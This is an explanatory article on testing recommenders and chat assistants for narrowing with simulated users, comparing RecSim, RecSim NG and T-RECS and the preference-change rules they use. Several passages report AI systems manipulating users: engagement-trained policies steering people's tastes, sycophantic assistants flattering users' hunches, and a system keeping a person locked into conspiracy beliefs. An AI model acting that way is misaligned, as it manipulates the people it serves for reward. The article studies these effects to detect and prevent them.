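# Testing AI Systems for Narrowing with Simulated Users Whose Preferences Change

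## What narrowing is and why it is tested on simulated people

A recommender system is a program that selects a few items to show a person from a catalogue too large to browse. For example, a viewer of a video service might watch two cooking videos on Monday and find slightly more cooking in her feed by Wednesday. She watches some of those videos too, partly because she likes cooking and partly because they are there, and the following week the share rises again. After six months, nine in ten videos in her feed are about cooking.

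The feed alone doesn't show whether the viewer has changed. Her tastes may be the same as before, and she would still watch astronomy if the feed offered any. Her tastes may have narrowed to match the feed. Or, if many of the videos claim that some diet cures arthritis, she may have become hard to persuade that the claim is false. All of these count as narrowing, which is a fall, relative to some stated comparison, in the variety of what a person sees, likes or chooses, or in how far she revises her beliefs on new evidence. Developers who want to catch narrowing before release can test their system with user simulators, which are programs that stand in for people, choosing among the items on offer and changing as a result. Chat assistants raise the same concern when people discuss their opinions with them.

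### Exposure, preferences and beliefs

Exposure means the items or arguments that a system shows a person, whether or not the person chooses them. Discussions of "filter bubbles" and "echo chambers" often fail to separate exposure from its effects. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) uses "filter bubble" for the limited selection a system serves and "echo chamber" for the way repeated exposure strengthens or weakens a person's interest.

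Exposure can narrow without attitudes changing. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of YouTube and ran four experiments on gun control and the minimum wage with 8,883 people. In three of the experiments, participants chose each next video from four suggestions. A slanted version of the recommender drew three of the four from the same side as the video just watched, while a balanced version drew two from each side. The slant changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but the surveys detected no polarizing effect on their attitudes. The result covers a single session of 15 to 30 minutes, and the researchers do not rule out effects from longer exposure.

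In a model, preferences can also narrow while exposure stays wide. Suppose that a person's interest in an item rises after a click and falls after a pass, and that higher interest makes the next click more likely. Jiang and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions on rules of this sort, interest in any item that keeps being shown will drift without limit, towards obsession or aversion. This happens even when the recommender picks items uniformly at random, though much more slowly. The proof does not establish whether real viewers follow such a rule.

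The readiness to revise beliefs can shrink without the other two being involved. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people, whose tastes play no part, who each estimate an unknown quantity and receive a fresh, unbiased reading at every step. A chat model pools everyone's current beliefs and reports the result back. People treat the report as independent evidence although it already contains their own opinion, so they count that opinion twice. The chat model then learns from their increased confidence and passes it round again. If the number of people multiplied by the chat model's trust in them and by their trust in it exceeds one, the group settles with growing confidence on a false value. For 100 people, trust of just over a tenth in each direction is enough. Fresh readings keep arriving, but they carry less and less weight against the repeated opinions.

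In practice, exposure and belief may well narrow together. *Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to agree with its user, and *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes how it could mislead even a person who reasons perfectly. The person states a hunch and asks for evidence, and the assistant supplies examples that fit the hunch when it should draw them from the world at large. The examples raise her confidence without bringing her closer to the truth. However, a drop in belief revision is not always a fault, because someone who has already seen a lot of good evidence should move less on the next piece. This is one reason the definition needs a comparison.

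### The loop

A system's policy is the rule it uses to decide what to show or say next, and a slate is the short list it shows at one step. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a policy that takes the history of slates and choices so far and produces the next slate. The person picks something and then changes a little, and the policy uses the updated history to produce another slate. A simulator needs two separate rules for the person. The choice model determines what the person picks, given their current preferences and the slate, and the transition rule determines how their preferences or beliefs change afterwards.

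There is also a slower feedback loop, in which the company periodically retrains the recommender on users' accumulated choices, including those that earlier recommendations brought about. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, simulated this with monthly retraining over two years, using purchase histories from Amazon and listening histories from the music site Last.fm. Repeated selection may reflect an existing preference, the influence of earlier exposure, or both, as *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out. But a recommender retrained this way would treat the cooking viewer's record as strong evidence of a love of cooking. Similarly, a chat assistant's last reply may influence the user's next prompt.

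None of this requires anyone to intend it, but training can push in the same direction. Carroll and colleagues note that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, because the catalogue holds more material for them or because people with strong tastes click more. A policy trained to maximize engagement over a long period therefore gains by moving people towards those preferences. For assistants, approval may do similar work. In two user studies, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared assistants with different degrees of sycophancy. Participants gave the "objective" one a mean respect rating of 3.66, against 4.47 for the most sycophantic, although the objective one went with a larger fall in agreement with the statement under discussion than the baseline assistant did. A developer who retrained on such ratings would presumably be selecting against the assistant that got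 people to reconsider. (Changes in people's confidence did not differ significantly between the versions, so the studies do not show sycophancy hardening anyone's beliefs.)

Whether the loop narrows people depends on the baseline, which is the run or state they are compared with. Barlacchi and colleagues varied how often their simulated people followed recommendations, from never to always. After two years, listeners who relied more on the recommender had more varied histories; among shoppers the difference was mild and depended on the algorithm. The recommender had therefore mostly broadened people compared with runs without recommendations. But when the researchers held reliance fixed and followed the same people month by month, variety fell throughout, under every algorithm and in both datasets, so everybody had narrowed relative to their own starting point. Four months earlier, Barlacchi,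 Lalli and colleagues (2025) had reported in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* that the loop increases individual diversity, based on a very similar simulation.

In the later result, variety also fell among simulated people who never followed a recommendation. The recommender cannot have caused that part of the decline, so something else in the simulation must have. One possible cause is the list from which unaided shoppers and listeners choose. Globally popular items make up 40 percent of it, the person's own past favourites another 40 percent, and things new to them only 20 percent. The researchers assumed these proportions.

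### Logs, live trials and simulation

Platforms hold enormous records of slates and choices, but these don't directly show how people would respond to a policy that was never run. Suppose the video service is considering a policy that gives a fifth of every slate to unfamiliar subjects. The log does not contain those slates, so it cannot contain anyone's choices from them. A deeper problem is that the viewers in the log had six months of the old feed. The new one would have changed them in slightly different ways, so they might choose differently even from an identical slate. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) attributes this gap to evaluating on a fixed log, where the feedback that new exposure would produce never returns to the system. Logs also record people's choices but not their preferences. Even so, Carroll and colleagues use logged slates and choices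 to train a model of changing users, which then predicts people's responses to a policy that nobody has run. They expect this approach to hold up better if the logs come from many diverse policies.

A live trial answers the question properly, but only for the policy and the period it covers. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Their survey company contacted 13,265 people, of whom 4,965 finished the trial. The team needed approval from a university ethics committee and informed consent from the participants. It also paid participants to stay on their assigned feed, but about one in seven did not report doing so most of the time. The results appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, almost two and a half years after the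 trial ended. A company testing its own product could move faster, but seven weeks is short compared with how long people use a feed, and a company cannot test every candidate policy this way.

Testing real people also raises an ethical problem, because a trial of whether a feed narrows people has to expose some of them to a feed that might. Carroll and colleagues give the same reason for not training on live users, since a policy still in training may be unsafe and those users would bear the side effects.

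Simulation avoids most of these difficulties. The same simulated viewer can use the old feed and then, from the same starting point, the new one, which is impossible with a real viewer. The simulator stores her preferences as numbers, so researchers can read them directly, and it can follow her for years. Barlacchi and colleagues ran eight recommenders on two datasets at five levels of reliance, five times each, producing 400 simulated two-year histories. Software has also made simulation easier. Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) offer *T-RECS*, a toolkit that can start a basic simulation in three lines of code, and RecSim is another such toolkit. Lucherini and colleagues argue that studying a system at a single moment gives little insight into effects that build up through repeated use, and suggest that this is one reason studies of filter bubbles disagree so much.

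A simulator cannot provide evidence that real people change according to its transition rule, because somebody has to write that rule or fit it to data under assumptions about how choices reveal preferences. A live trial needs no such rule because its participants are real people.

### Charging for change

Once a simulator can measure unwanted change, a developer can train a system to avoid that change as well as report it. The idea comes from work on side effects, such as *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), in which a program's reward for a task is reduced by a penalty for how far it has moved the world from a baseline state. If a robot crosses a room quickly but breaks a vase on the way, the penalty for the vase outweighs the extra reward for speed. For a feed, the task reward would be engagement, and the training penalty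 would apply to shifts in the viewer's preferences.

A system that uses the starting state as its baseline, which is the natural choice, may try to prevent changes that would have happened without it. Krakovna and colleagues built a toy world in which a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. A program penalized for every irreversible departure from the starting state takes the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. People's tastes also change on their own. Carroll and colleagues recognize in their 2022 work that blindly optimizing for closeness to a user's initial preferences would produce a system that actively tries to keep those preferences from changing.

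Suppose the company installs a new policy when the cooking viewer's feed and taste have both reached 90 percent cooking. With a more varied feed, her taste would have fallen to 50 percent by the end of the year, but the new policy holds it at 90. If the penalty is based on how far her taste moves from where it was when the policy was installed, this policy receives none, while a policy that let her interests widen would be penalized for a shift of 40 points.

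*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem closely related to narrowing, called "reward lock-in". In its example, an AI system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material, but he returns to his ordinary self if the system does nothing. If training begins when Bob already believes the conspiracy theories, and the system optimizes for what he wants at that moment, the best policy is to keep showing him the material forever. Asking him again later may not help, because the policy has maintained the beliefs that shape his answer. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the worry to whole societies, where assistants that adapt to people's past preferences could keep users attached to values they would otherwise have outgrown.

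The trial on X found something similar in real people. Three quarters of the participants were using the algorithmic feed before the trial began, and moving them to the chronological feed had no significant effect on their political attitudes. Anyone who had studied only this group might have concluded that the algorithm had no effect. Among those who started on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved an overall index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction. Gauthier and colleagues trace part of the asymmetry to accounts that people began to follow under the algorithm and kept following without it. The shift was in political direction, not variety, but tests of narrowing also need to account for where users start.

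A better comparison is with what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues (2024) define influence as a departure from how a person's preferences would have evolved had the system done nothing. By that definition, keeping Bob a believer does count as influence. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) likewise compares preferences under a candidate policy with those under a baseline, and limits the gap between them both in total and at each step. For recommenders, Carroll and colleagues (2022) use a random feed to stand in for having no system. This choice affects the result because, in the model of Jiang and colleagues, a random feed also drives interests to extremes. A comparison with it would therefore count only the effect beyond what the random feed causes.

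The year a viewer would have had with a varied feed exists only in the simulator. If the simulator's transition rule lets tastes widen again whenever a feed loosens, the policy that held her at 90 percent cooking receives a large penalty, but if the rule leaves tastes unchanged until something pushes them, the same policy and viewer produce no penalty. The simulator generates both the change in tastes that the penalty measures and the baseline for comparison. It is therefore unclear how far the penalty can be trusted, since the person who wrote the transition rule has already determined much of the result.

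## Choosing a simulation platform

A developer can write a simulator of changing users from scratch, as most researchers have. Lucherini and colleagues surveyed 15 simulation studies of recommenders, online information and opinion, and found that 12 used software the researchers had built themselves. Those who studied filter bubbles also each defined the term differently. When two such studies reach different results, the cause could be their assumptions about people, their measures or a mistake in the code, and an outsider is unlikely to find out which.

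A shared platform supplies the parts that every simulation needs, such as the loop between the recommender and simulated users, a few standard choice models and a record of what happened. Developers still have to write most of the transition rule themselves. Google's RecSim and RecSim NG and Princeton's T-RECS differ in how much they help with this.

### RecSim

Google released RecSim in 2019 for research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. *RECSIM* (Ie, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) divides the simulated world into a user model, a document model and a choice model. The user model contains the transition rule and draws each person at random from a population that the developer specifies. The document model draws items the same way, and RecSim calls them documents even when they are videos. In one standard choice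 model, the multinomial logit, the chance that a user chooses an item is proportional to the exponential of its appeal, so the most appealing item is chosen often but not always.

A program called the simulator passes information between these models and the recommender. For the cooking viewer, one round would go like this:

1. The simulator gets the viewer's full state from the user model and a set of candidate videos from the document model.
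2. It gives the recommender the candidates and the visible part of her state, such as her age group, but withholds her interests and satisfaction.
3. The recommender applies its current policy and returns a slate.
4. The simulator gives the slate and the viewer's full state to the choice model.
5. The choice model produces her choice, along with other responses such as how long she watches.
6. The simulator reports the result to the user model, which updates her state, and to the recommender, which can update its policy.

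The recommender therefore has to guess her tastes from her behaviour, as a real one would.

Ie and colleagues also write the loop as a formula for the probability of a trajectory, meaning a whole history of slates, choices and observations. Each step contributes five factors:

p(Dₜ) × p(Aₜ | Dₜ, Hₜ₋₁) × p(cₜ | Aₜ, zₜ₋₁) × p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, Aₜ, cₜ) × p(oₜ | zₜ)

D is the set of candidates, A the slate, H the visible history, c the choice, z the person's full state and o what the recommender observes of it. From left to right, the factors describe which videos are available, the policy, the choice model, the transition rule and what the recommender observes. If the viewer has a 60 percent chance of picking a cooking video from the slate, and that pick has an 80 percent chance of raising her interest in cooking, the probability of both is 0.48. The probability of a recorded trajectory is the product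 of the starting state's probability and the factors at every step, summed over all possible sequences of hidden states.

Because the factors are separate, a developer can test how much a finding of narrowing depends on the transition rule by replacing that rule and leaving everything else unchanged. But logs leave out the hidden states, so the probability of a log is a sum over those states. Two simulators with different transition rules may therefore give the same log the same probability but differ on whether the viewer's tastes changed.

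#### Shifting interests, chocolate and kale

In one of RecSim's environments, each simulated user has an interest between −1 and 1 in each of several topics, and these interests shift with what she consumes. One rule that Ie and colleagues suggest moves an interest I up or down at random by y|I|(1 − |I|), where y sets the strength. With y at 0.2, an interest of 0.5 moves by 0.05 and an interest of 0.9 by only 0.018. An interest near zero hardly moves. A developer who adopts this rule therefore assumes that a user who is indifferent to astronomy will stay more or less indifferent however much of it she watches, and that a complete obsession is permanent.

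Some topics in this environment have better documents than others, and people may start out liking the low-quality topics. Good documents use up less of a person's limited time, so she stays longer. A recommender that plans ahead therefore scores well by moving people's interests towards the high-quality topics. The score is total engagement, which doesn't measure how many topics a person ends up liking. Suppose a policy takes a person who likes cooking, history and astronomy and leaves her liking only astronomy. If astronomy has the best documents, the policy may score very well, but it would fail a test for narrowing.

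Another environment places every document on a scale from "chocolate", which people engage with heavily straight away, to "kale", which engages them less but tends to raise their satisfaction. Satisfaction changes slowly and at random, so a learning program has trouble connecting a recommendation with its later effect on satisfaction. Martin Mladenov and others used the environment to test two remedies. One makes the recommender repeat its action for a set number of steps, and the other subtracts a constant from its reward whenever the features of its slate change. With repetition, the learned policies performed almost as well as if the recommender could see satisfaction directly. Both remedies have a drawback for work on narrowing, because they discourage variety from one slate to the next. But the same mechanism could be used to penalize narrowing during training, since RecSim lets developers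 wrap a recommender in a layer that alters its reward.

Ie and colleagues wrote that they did not expect anyone to deploy policies learned in simulation in live systems. They also advised against using the bundled environments as benchmarks, except for research on the specific phenomena involved. Mladenov and Hsu (2019), who announced the platform for Google in *RecSim*, were slightly more hopeful and thought it might support transfer to real systems "in certain cases". A test before release uses a simulator to judge a policy that may have been developed elsewhere, but it still needs simulated users who respond as real ones would. The RecSim team did not set out to provide them.

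### RecSim NG

*RecSim NG* (Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues, 2021), the successor to RecSim, allows any number of parties to interact, including viewers, video makers and the recommender. The developer writes an "entity" for each kind of party, gives it "behaviours" such as choosing or changing its mind, and connects the entities in a "story". The larger difference from RecSim is that the platform can estimate a user model's parameters from recorded behaviour.

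Its example of a user model represents an item as a point F in a space of features and a person's interests as another point, S. The closer an item is to her interests, the likelier she is to choose it. After she consumes it, her interests change as follows:

new S = old S + λq(F − old S) + noise

Here q is the item's quality, from −1 to 1, and λ is her sensitivity. With λ at 0.1 and a video of quality 0.5, each viewing closes 5 percent of the gap between her interests and the video. Ignoring noise, twenty viewings of similar videos close about 64 percent of it. A video with negative quality moves her interests away from it. The equation has no term for boredom or for a pull back toward her old interests.

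The developer could guess λ or estimate it. RecSim NG can compute how probable a recorded trajectory is under the model, and how that probability would change with a small change in each parameter. A fitting program can then do maximum likelihood estimation by repeatedly adjusting the parameters to raise the probability. Real logs don't record people's interests, so the platform also supports expectation-maximization. A sampler draws plausible histories of each person's interests, given their recorded choices and the current parameters. The program then adjusts the parameters to make those histories and choices more probable together, and the two steps repeat. *Flexible, Scalable, Differentiable Simulation of Recommender Systems with RecSim NG* (Mladenov and Hsu, 2021) describes this as running the simulation "in reverse", from clicks and ratings to the preferences that most likely produced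 them.

Sampling also lets developers represent uncertainty. They can treat a parameter such as sensitivity as unknown within some range, and the sampler returns a spread of values that fit the data instead of a single best one. A careful developer would then run the policy on simulated users from across the spread and report how often it narrowed them. The spread covers only uncertainty about parameter values. If people get bored and the equation leaves out boredom, changing λ won't correct the omission.

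The published demonstration of fitting solves an easier problem than the real one. Mladenov and colleagues generated data from one simulated population and fitted a second model to those data. Each simulated person's interests stayed fixed, while their satisfaction rose when the best item on the slate improved and fell when it got worse, by an amount that depended on the person's sensitivity. The fitting program had direct access to satisfaction, and it recovered the parameters used to generate the data. This is good evidence that the procedure works when the model has the right form, but since interests never changed, it is no evidence that the procedure can learn transition rules for them.

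A separate demonstration trained a recommender by reinforcement learning on batches of 1,000 simulated people over 100 steps. The recommender saw only the last 15 items each person had consumed, and engagement improved during training. As in RecSim, the long-run incentive was to nudge people towards high-quality topics.

RecSim NG can also simulate narrowing that begins when the catalogue becomes less diverse, which a simulator with a fixed catalogue cannot. In another experiment, 2,000 simulated people with fixed interests received recommendations from 80 content providers over 300 periods, and providers with larger audiences produced more. A recommender that always showed each person the closest matches gave popular providers a growing share of the catalogue. One that gave neglected providers a moderate boost raised average cumulative utility from 130.77 to 161.34, but stronger boosts lowered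 it again because the recommendations were too far from people's interests. Mladenov and colleagues measured utility rather than variety, but they attribute the closest-match recommender's lower utility to the catalogue's loss of diversity.

### T-RECS

Lucherini and colleagues at Princeton designed T-RECS for social scientists as well as engineers. A simulation consists of users, items, content creators, a recommender (which they call the model) and metrics. T-RECS stores each user's actual preferences separately from the model's predictions of them. At every step, the model scores the items and shows each user a selection, sometimes with random items mixed in. Each user normally picks one, the model updates, and the metrics record the outcome. A step doesn't represent a fixed length of time, so a result after 100 steps doesn't show how many days the effect would take.

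A minimal simulation creates a recommender with `trecs.models.ContentFiltering()`, runs it with `run(timesteps=10)` and collects the results with `get_measurements()`. Users' preferences don't change during this run because the `drift` setting defaults to 0. This setting, listed under *Components* in the official documentation, ranges from 0 to 1 and controls how far a user's preferences turn towards each item she interacts with. If a developer leaves it at 0, no recommender will narrow users' preferences in the simulation.

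The `drift` setting can be explained by picturing preferences and items as arrows, with similar arrows pointing in similar directions. Thantu, in a student report that uses T-RECS, explains that the user's arrow turns towards the arrow of each item the user chooses. With `drift` at 0.1, each choice closes a tenth of the remaining angle. If the viewer's arrow starts at right angles to the cooking videos, choosing one turns it by 9 degrees, and after ten choices it is 31 degrees away from them. Items that she sees and ignores have no effect, whereas in RecSim's formula the slate itself can change her preferences. Rules based on psychology, in which people also tire of things or turn against them, would need custom code.

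#### Two replications and an extension

Lucherini and colleagues tested T-RECS by repeating two earlier studies. In the first, Chaney and colleagues had found that a recommender makes people's behaviour more alike when it learns from choices that its own recommendations influenced. Lucherini and colleagues simulated 100 steps with ten new items at each, and ran every recommender 400 times in two ways, training it either once or at every step. Repeated training made people's behaviour much more alike, as in the original study. The second study, by Goel and colleagues, examined how posts spread on Twitter, using networks of 25 million users. The replication used networks of one million. With matching settings, about one post in a thousand became popular in both studies.

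The exercise also showed how hard it is to replicate a simulation from its written description. The team held meetings over the meaning of single sentences because they could not tell, for example, whether a new item stayed in a person's list after it first appeared. They eliminated many possible readings until they reached the one whose results most resembled the original. Choosing a version partly by its results was a sensible way to test the software, but it weakens the replication as independent support for the finding.

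The researchers then reused the code to study creators who respond to their audience. Each creator began with a broad range of items and shifted towards whatever people had just chosen. The team measured this range by its entropy, which is high when a creator's output is spread evenly over many attributes and low when it is concentrated on a few. Entropy fell under every recommender, including one that chose items at random, and it fell further under recommenders based on popularity or social ties. As in the model of Jiang and colleagues, using the random recommender as a baseline would therefore hide part of the decline. Lucherini and colleagues do not call this narrowing harmful, since creators may only be learning what people like. The team also devised a new measure of similarity, because the one used by Chaney and colleagues did not work well with a changing catalogue.

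### Maintenance and newer platforms

All three platforms are aging. RecSim's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, offers a ready-built version for Python 2, which lost official support in 2020. Its instructions call for a 1.x release of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. The software index Ecosyste.ms dates the last change to RecSim's code to January 2022 and the last change to RecSim NG's to April 2022. Google describes neither as an officially supported product. T-RECS was updated more recently. In January 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed a change from November 2024 and 22 open issues. Its developers still call the documentation a first draft.

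Some later projects focus on parts of the problem. *Algorithmic Drift* (2024) proposes a framework for testing recommenders before deployment. Its simulated users can resist the algorithm or follow its suggestions out of inertia, and it includes two measures of how far their preferences drift. RECGym, a recommender environment for reinforcement learning, allows for preference change, but developers who write a custom user model with SCOPE-RL's *recgym.envs.simulator.base* must define that change themselves. Informfully's *User Simulator* simulates people browsing a news feed that the system reorders during a single session. Other new platforms, such as RecLoop, use language models to simulate users.

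SMORES lets simulated users leave a recommender, which the older platforms don't offer ready-made. Buhayh, Canel and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem*, simulate a general recommender and a specialist one, using data on films, books and video games. After two rounds, users whose recent recommendations have been poor enough can switch. The researchers vary whether a user's history moves with her and whether the old recommender keeps a copy. This matters for narrowing because a viewer tired of cooking videos may go elsewhere, and whether she escapes those videos could depend on whether her history follows her. However, each user's usefulness score depends on one preference vector with no time index, so switching recommenders does not by itself change her tastes.

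For a quick test of exposure, or of tastes that simply follow users' choices, T-RECS is the easiest platform to start with. RecSim NG suits a developer who wants to estimate a user model from logs and then train a system against it, although in late 2026 copying its design into current software may be less work than reviving the original. Neither platform is much use for testing a chat assistant in conversation. RecSim NG could represent a model like that of Qiu and colleagues, in which beliefs are numbers passed between a group and a chat model, but the developer would have to write all the rules.

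| Need | RecSim | RecSim NG | T-RECS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | Yes; the developer decides what the recommender sees | Yes, with tools to infer it from recorded behaviour | Yes; actual and predicted preferences are separate |
| Preference change | Yes; the developer writes or adapts a transition rule | Yes; the developer writes a rule or assembles one from supplied parts | Yes, through `drift`, which is off by default |
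| Many interacting users | Limited; one user at a time in the original design, with basic classes for several added later | Yes, along with creators and other parties | Yes, through a shared recommender, creators or a social network |
| Training by reinforcement learning | Yes; this is its main purpose, and it includes example agents | Yes, including training through the simulator's own gradients | Not its purpose; the developer would have to add it |
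| Fitting to data | The developer fits the parameters elsewhere | Yes, by maximum likelihood or sampling | Accepts user profiles that the developer has estimated elsewhere |

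## Specifying how simulated people's preferences change

Two simulators with the same platform, catalogue and choice model can give different results on whether a policy narrows people, because their transition rules differ. Most of these rules resemble an effect psychologists have studied, although the researchers who write them don't always say which. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) recommend that developers first name the effect, then write it as a formula, simulate it to look for implausible predictions, and test its predictions against data from a working recommender. They formulated and simulated three effects (mere exposure, operant conditioning and hedonic adaptation) but left the tests against recommender data to others.

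A small example helps compare the rules. A viewer has an interest of 0.6 in topic A and 0.4 in topic B, and at each of ten steps the system shows her whichever topic interests her more. The entropy of her interest is −(p log₂ p + q log₂ q), where p and q are her interests in A and B. It is 1 bit when her interest is evenly split and 0 when it is all in one topic. Her entropy starts at 0.971 bits.

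### No change

If her preferences never change, the system shows her topic A ten times, and at the end her interest still has an entropy of 0.971 bits while her exposure has an entropy of zero. Only the feed can narrow in this case, as in T-RECS with `drift` set to 0.

Multi-armed bandit algorithms, which learn what to recommend by trying options and favouring those that score well, often also assume that people's preferences stay fixed. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on paid online workers, who rated 50 comics from five series on a nine-point scale in less than half an hour. One group of 40 rotated through the series, one comic at a time, while another group of 38 read ten comics from one series before starting the next. Both groups read the same comics, so if their tastes were fixed, each series should have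 earned about the same average rating from both, but three of the five did not. The largest gap was 0.57 points, for a series of liberal political cartoons that people liked better in rotation.

Daily and occasional comic readers had opposite preferences, which the averages don't show. The 33 daily readers rated every series higher in a block than in rotation, by 0.39 to 0.69 points, while the 45 occasional readers rated every series higher in rotation, by 0.55 to 1.48 points. The groups are small, and a rating may reflect contrast with the previous comic instead of a change in taste. Still, the result is evidence against giving simulated people fixed preferences, or giving them all the same rule for how their preferences change.

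### Mere exposure

People tend to grow fonder of things as they become familiar. Psychologists call this the mere-exposure effect, and Curmei and colleagues write it as

new π = π + γ(v − π)

where π is the list of numbers that represents a person's preferences, v is the corresponding list for the item on show, and γ is a rate between 0 and 1. This is RecSim NG's interest equation without the noise and the item's quality, so every showing draws her closer, whether or not she enjoys the item.

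At a rate of 0.1, each showing of topic A removes a tenth of the viewer's remaining interest in B. After ten steps, B's share is 0.4 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.14, and A's is 0.86. The entropy of her interests has fallen to about 0.58 bits. The log of slates looks the same as it would with fixed tastes, since the system showed topic A ten times in both cases. A developer could tell the two cases apart by offering both topics at the end. If the viewer chooses in proportion to her interests, she picks A 60 percent of the time if her tastes are fixed and 86 percent if they change.

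Curmei and colleagues simulated mere exposure at the same rate with several recommenders. A recommender that always showed the item with the highest predicted rating moved a person's preferences to a single item, where they stayed. One that chose items at random moved preferences towards the middle of the catalogue, where a person has no strong liking for anything. A random feed used as a baseline therefore weakens interests under this rule, whereas in the model of Jiang and colleagues it drives them to extremes.

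There is extensive evidence for the effect, but most of it comes from settings unlike recommender systems. Many experiments used meaningless images, such as Japanese characters shown to people who couldn't read them. In one of the closer studies that Curmei and colleagues collect, people saw pictures of invented products in different proportions, and their liking rose by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale with each further exposure. When the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar a product was, the gain fell to 0.03 points. *SimUSER* (2025), which uses language models to simulate viewers, treats a growing preference for over-represented film genres as a sign of realism. This check is reasonable only if real viewers respond the same way.

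### Satiation and hedonic adaptation

Streaming records suggest that repeated listening raises interest in a song only up to a point. Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022), in *Discovery Dynamics*, followed 125,000 listeners through 40 encounters with songs from seven new albums, counting a song as heard if it played for at least 30 seconds. Interest rose at first, peaked at about the twelfth encounter and then declined. For 30 classic rock albums, which most listeners presumably knew already, it only declined. The rise for new albums was slight, from about a 79 percent chance of listening on the second encounter to 79.5 percent on the twelfth, and the chance then fell to 75 percent by the fortieth. These figures come from a fitted curve, which is rough because the real one is lopsided. The sample leaves out anyone who tired of a song early and stopped coming across it. Sguerra and colleagues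 cite a meta-analysis of 81 articles in which liking generally followed the same rise and fall, though not for sounds.

Narrowing concerns whole topics, and a listener who is tired of a song may still love the genre. There is some evidence that people tire of topics too. *CIRS* (2022), which studied 34 million views on the Chinese video app Kuaishou, reports that satisfaction drops as items or whole categories repeat more often.

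In the two-topic example, an illustrative satiation rule takes a tenth of the weight of whichever topic the system shows and moves it to the other. Topic A falls from 0.6 to 0.54 and then to 0.486, which puts B ahead, so the system shows B at the third step and alternates between the topics from then on. After ten steps, the viewer has seen A six times and B four, and her weights are about 0.48 and 0.52, with an entropy of 0.999 bits. Her interests are slightly more even than at the start, whereas the same policy narrowed them under mere exposure.

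Published rules usually let people recover from boredom with an item. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020) gives each item a satiation level that rises each time the item is shown and falls while it isn't, so enjoyment comes back. *Understanding Fashion Cycles as a Social Choice* (2010) makes boredom proportional to past use, with older use counting less. It argues that people with fixed tastes would go to the same restaurant every night, which they don't. That assumes people always choose their favourite. With a choice model that includes chance, such as RecSim's multinomial logit, fixed tastes also produce variety.

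Both models separate a person's underlying taste from her current appetite. A test of narrowing needs that distinction because a viewer who has had enough cooking videos for one evening still likes cooking.

Hedonic adaptation is the tendency of happiness to return to its usual level after good or bad events. As a rule for preferences it becomes

new π = π + γ(π̄ − π)

where π̄ is a fixed baseline. The item on show doesn't appear in the formula at all. In the studies that Curmei and colleagues collect, liking faded quickly: by 4.5 points out of 100 over three days for a sticker that students had chosen themselves, by about 12 points over three short viewings of a painting, and by 15 points between ten seconds and one minute into a song. Yet in each case people were losing interest in something they kept seeing or hearing. That fits satiation at least as well as a drift that takes no account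 of content.

The pull towards a baseline has most effect when combined with other rules. Suppose the viewer's baseline is her original 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and that mere exposure and the pull towards the baseline both have a rate of 0.1. After ten showings of A, B's share is 0.22 and entropy is 0.76 bits. B's share never falls below 0.2, however long the run lasts, and it climbs back towards 0.4 once the showings stop. A developer who includes this rule has therefore assumed that no feed can narrow a person permanently. If the baseline comes from logs, earlier recommendations may already have shaped it.

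### Operant conditioning

Operant conditioning is learning from reward and punishment, as when a rat learns to press a button that releases food. For recommendations, Curmei and colleagues treat surprise as the reward or punishment:

new π = π + γ|s|(sign(s)v − π)

The surprise, s, is the viewer's latest rating minus a weighted average of her earlier ones, with an arctangent to limit its size. Her preferences move towards a video if it beats her expectations and towards its opposite, −v, if it disappoints her.

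Disappointment has the stronger effect because it moves the user's preferences toward the opposite of the video, which is usually further from them than the video is. Suppose that her liking for a single topic is 0.8, the video is at 1, its opposite is at −1, and γ|s| is 0.05. A good surprise raises her liking by 0.01, while an equally large bad one lowers it by 0.09.

In simulation, this makes preferences rise and collapse in cycles. A recommender that always picks the top prediction keeps showing similar items, and the viewer's liking for them rises along with her expectations. Once her expectations catch up, a little random noise is enough to disappoint her. Her liking drops, the next showing disappoints her more, and she ends up with almost no preference for anything until a lucky surprise restarts the cycle. Curmei and colleagues know of no such cycles in the psychological literature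 and suggest weakening the response to bad surprises. They acknowledge that operant conditioning is a theory of behaviour, so applying it to preferences requires an extra assumption.

The best evidence that surprise affects people online comes from studies of when people post. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) analysed over a million posts. For about 70 percent of the Instagram users in the data, a model in which people learn from likes described the timing of posts better than a model without learning. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models on 2,696 users of Twitter, now X. The best models combined reward learning with habit, a tendency to keep posting at the recent pace regardless of the response.

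Turner and colleagues also simulated data from every model and checked whether people post again sooner after a post earns more likes than they expected, which is a signature of reward learning. This pattern appeared in the real data and in data from the models with reward learning, but not in data from the others. That rules out the other models, at least for posting, but it isn't evidence that an unexpectedly good astronomy video makes people like astronomy more.

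### Rules that amplify preferences

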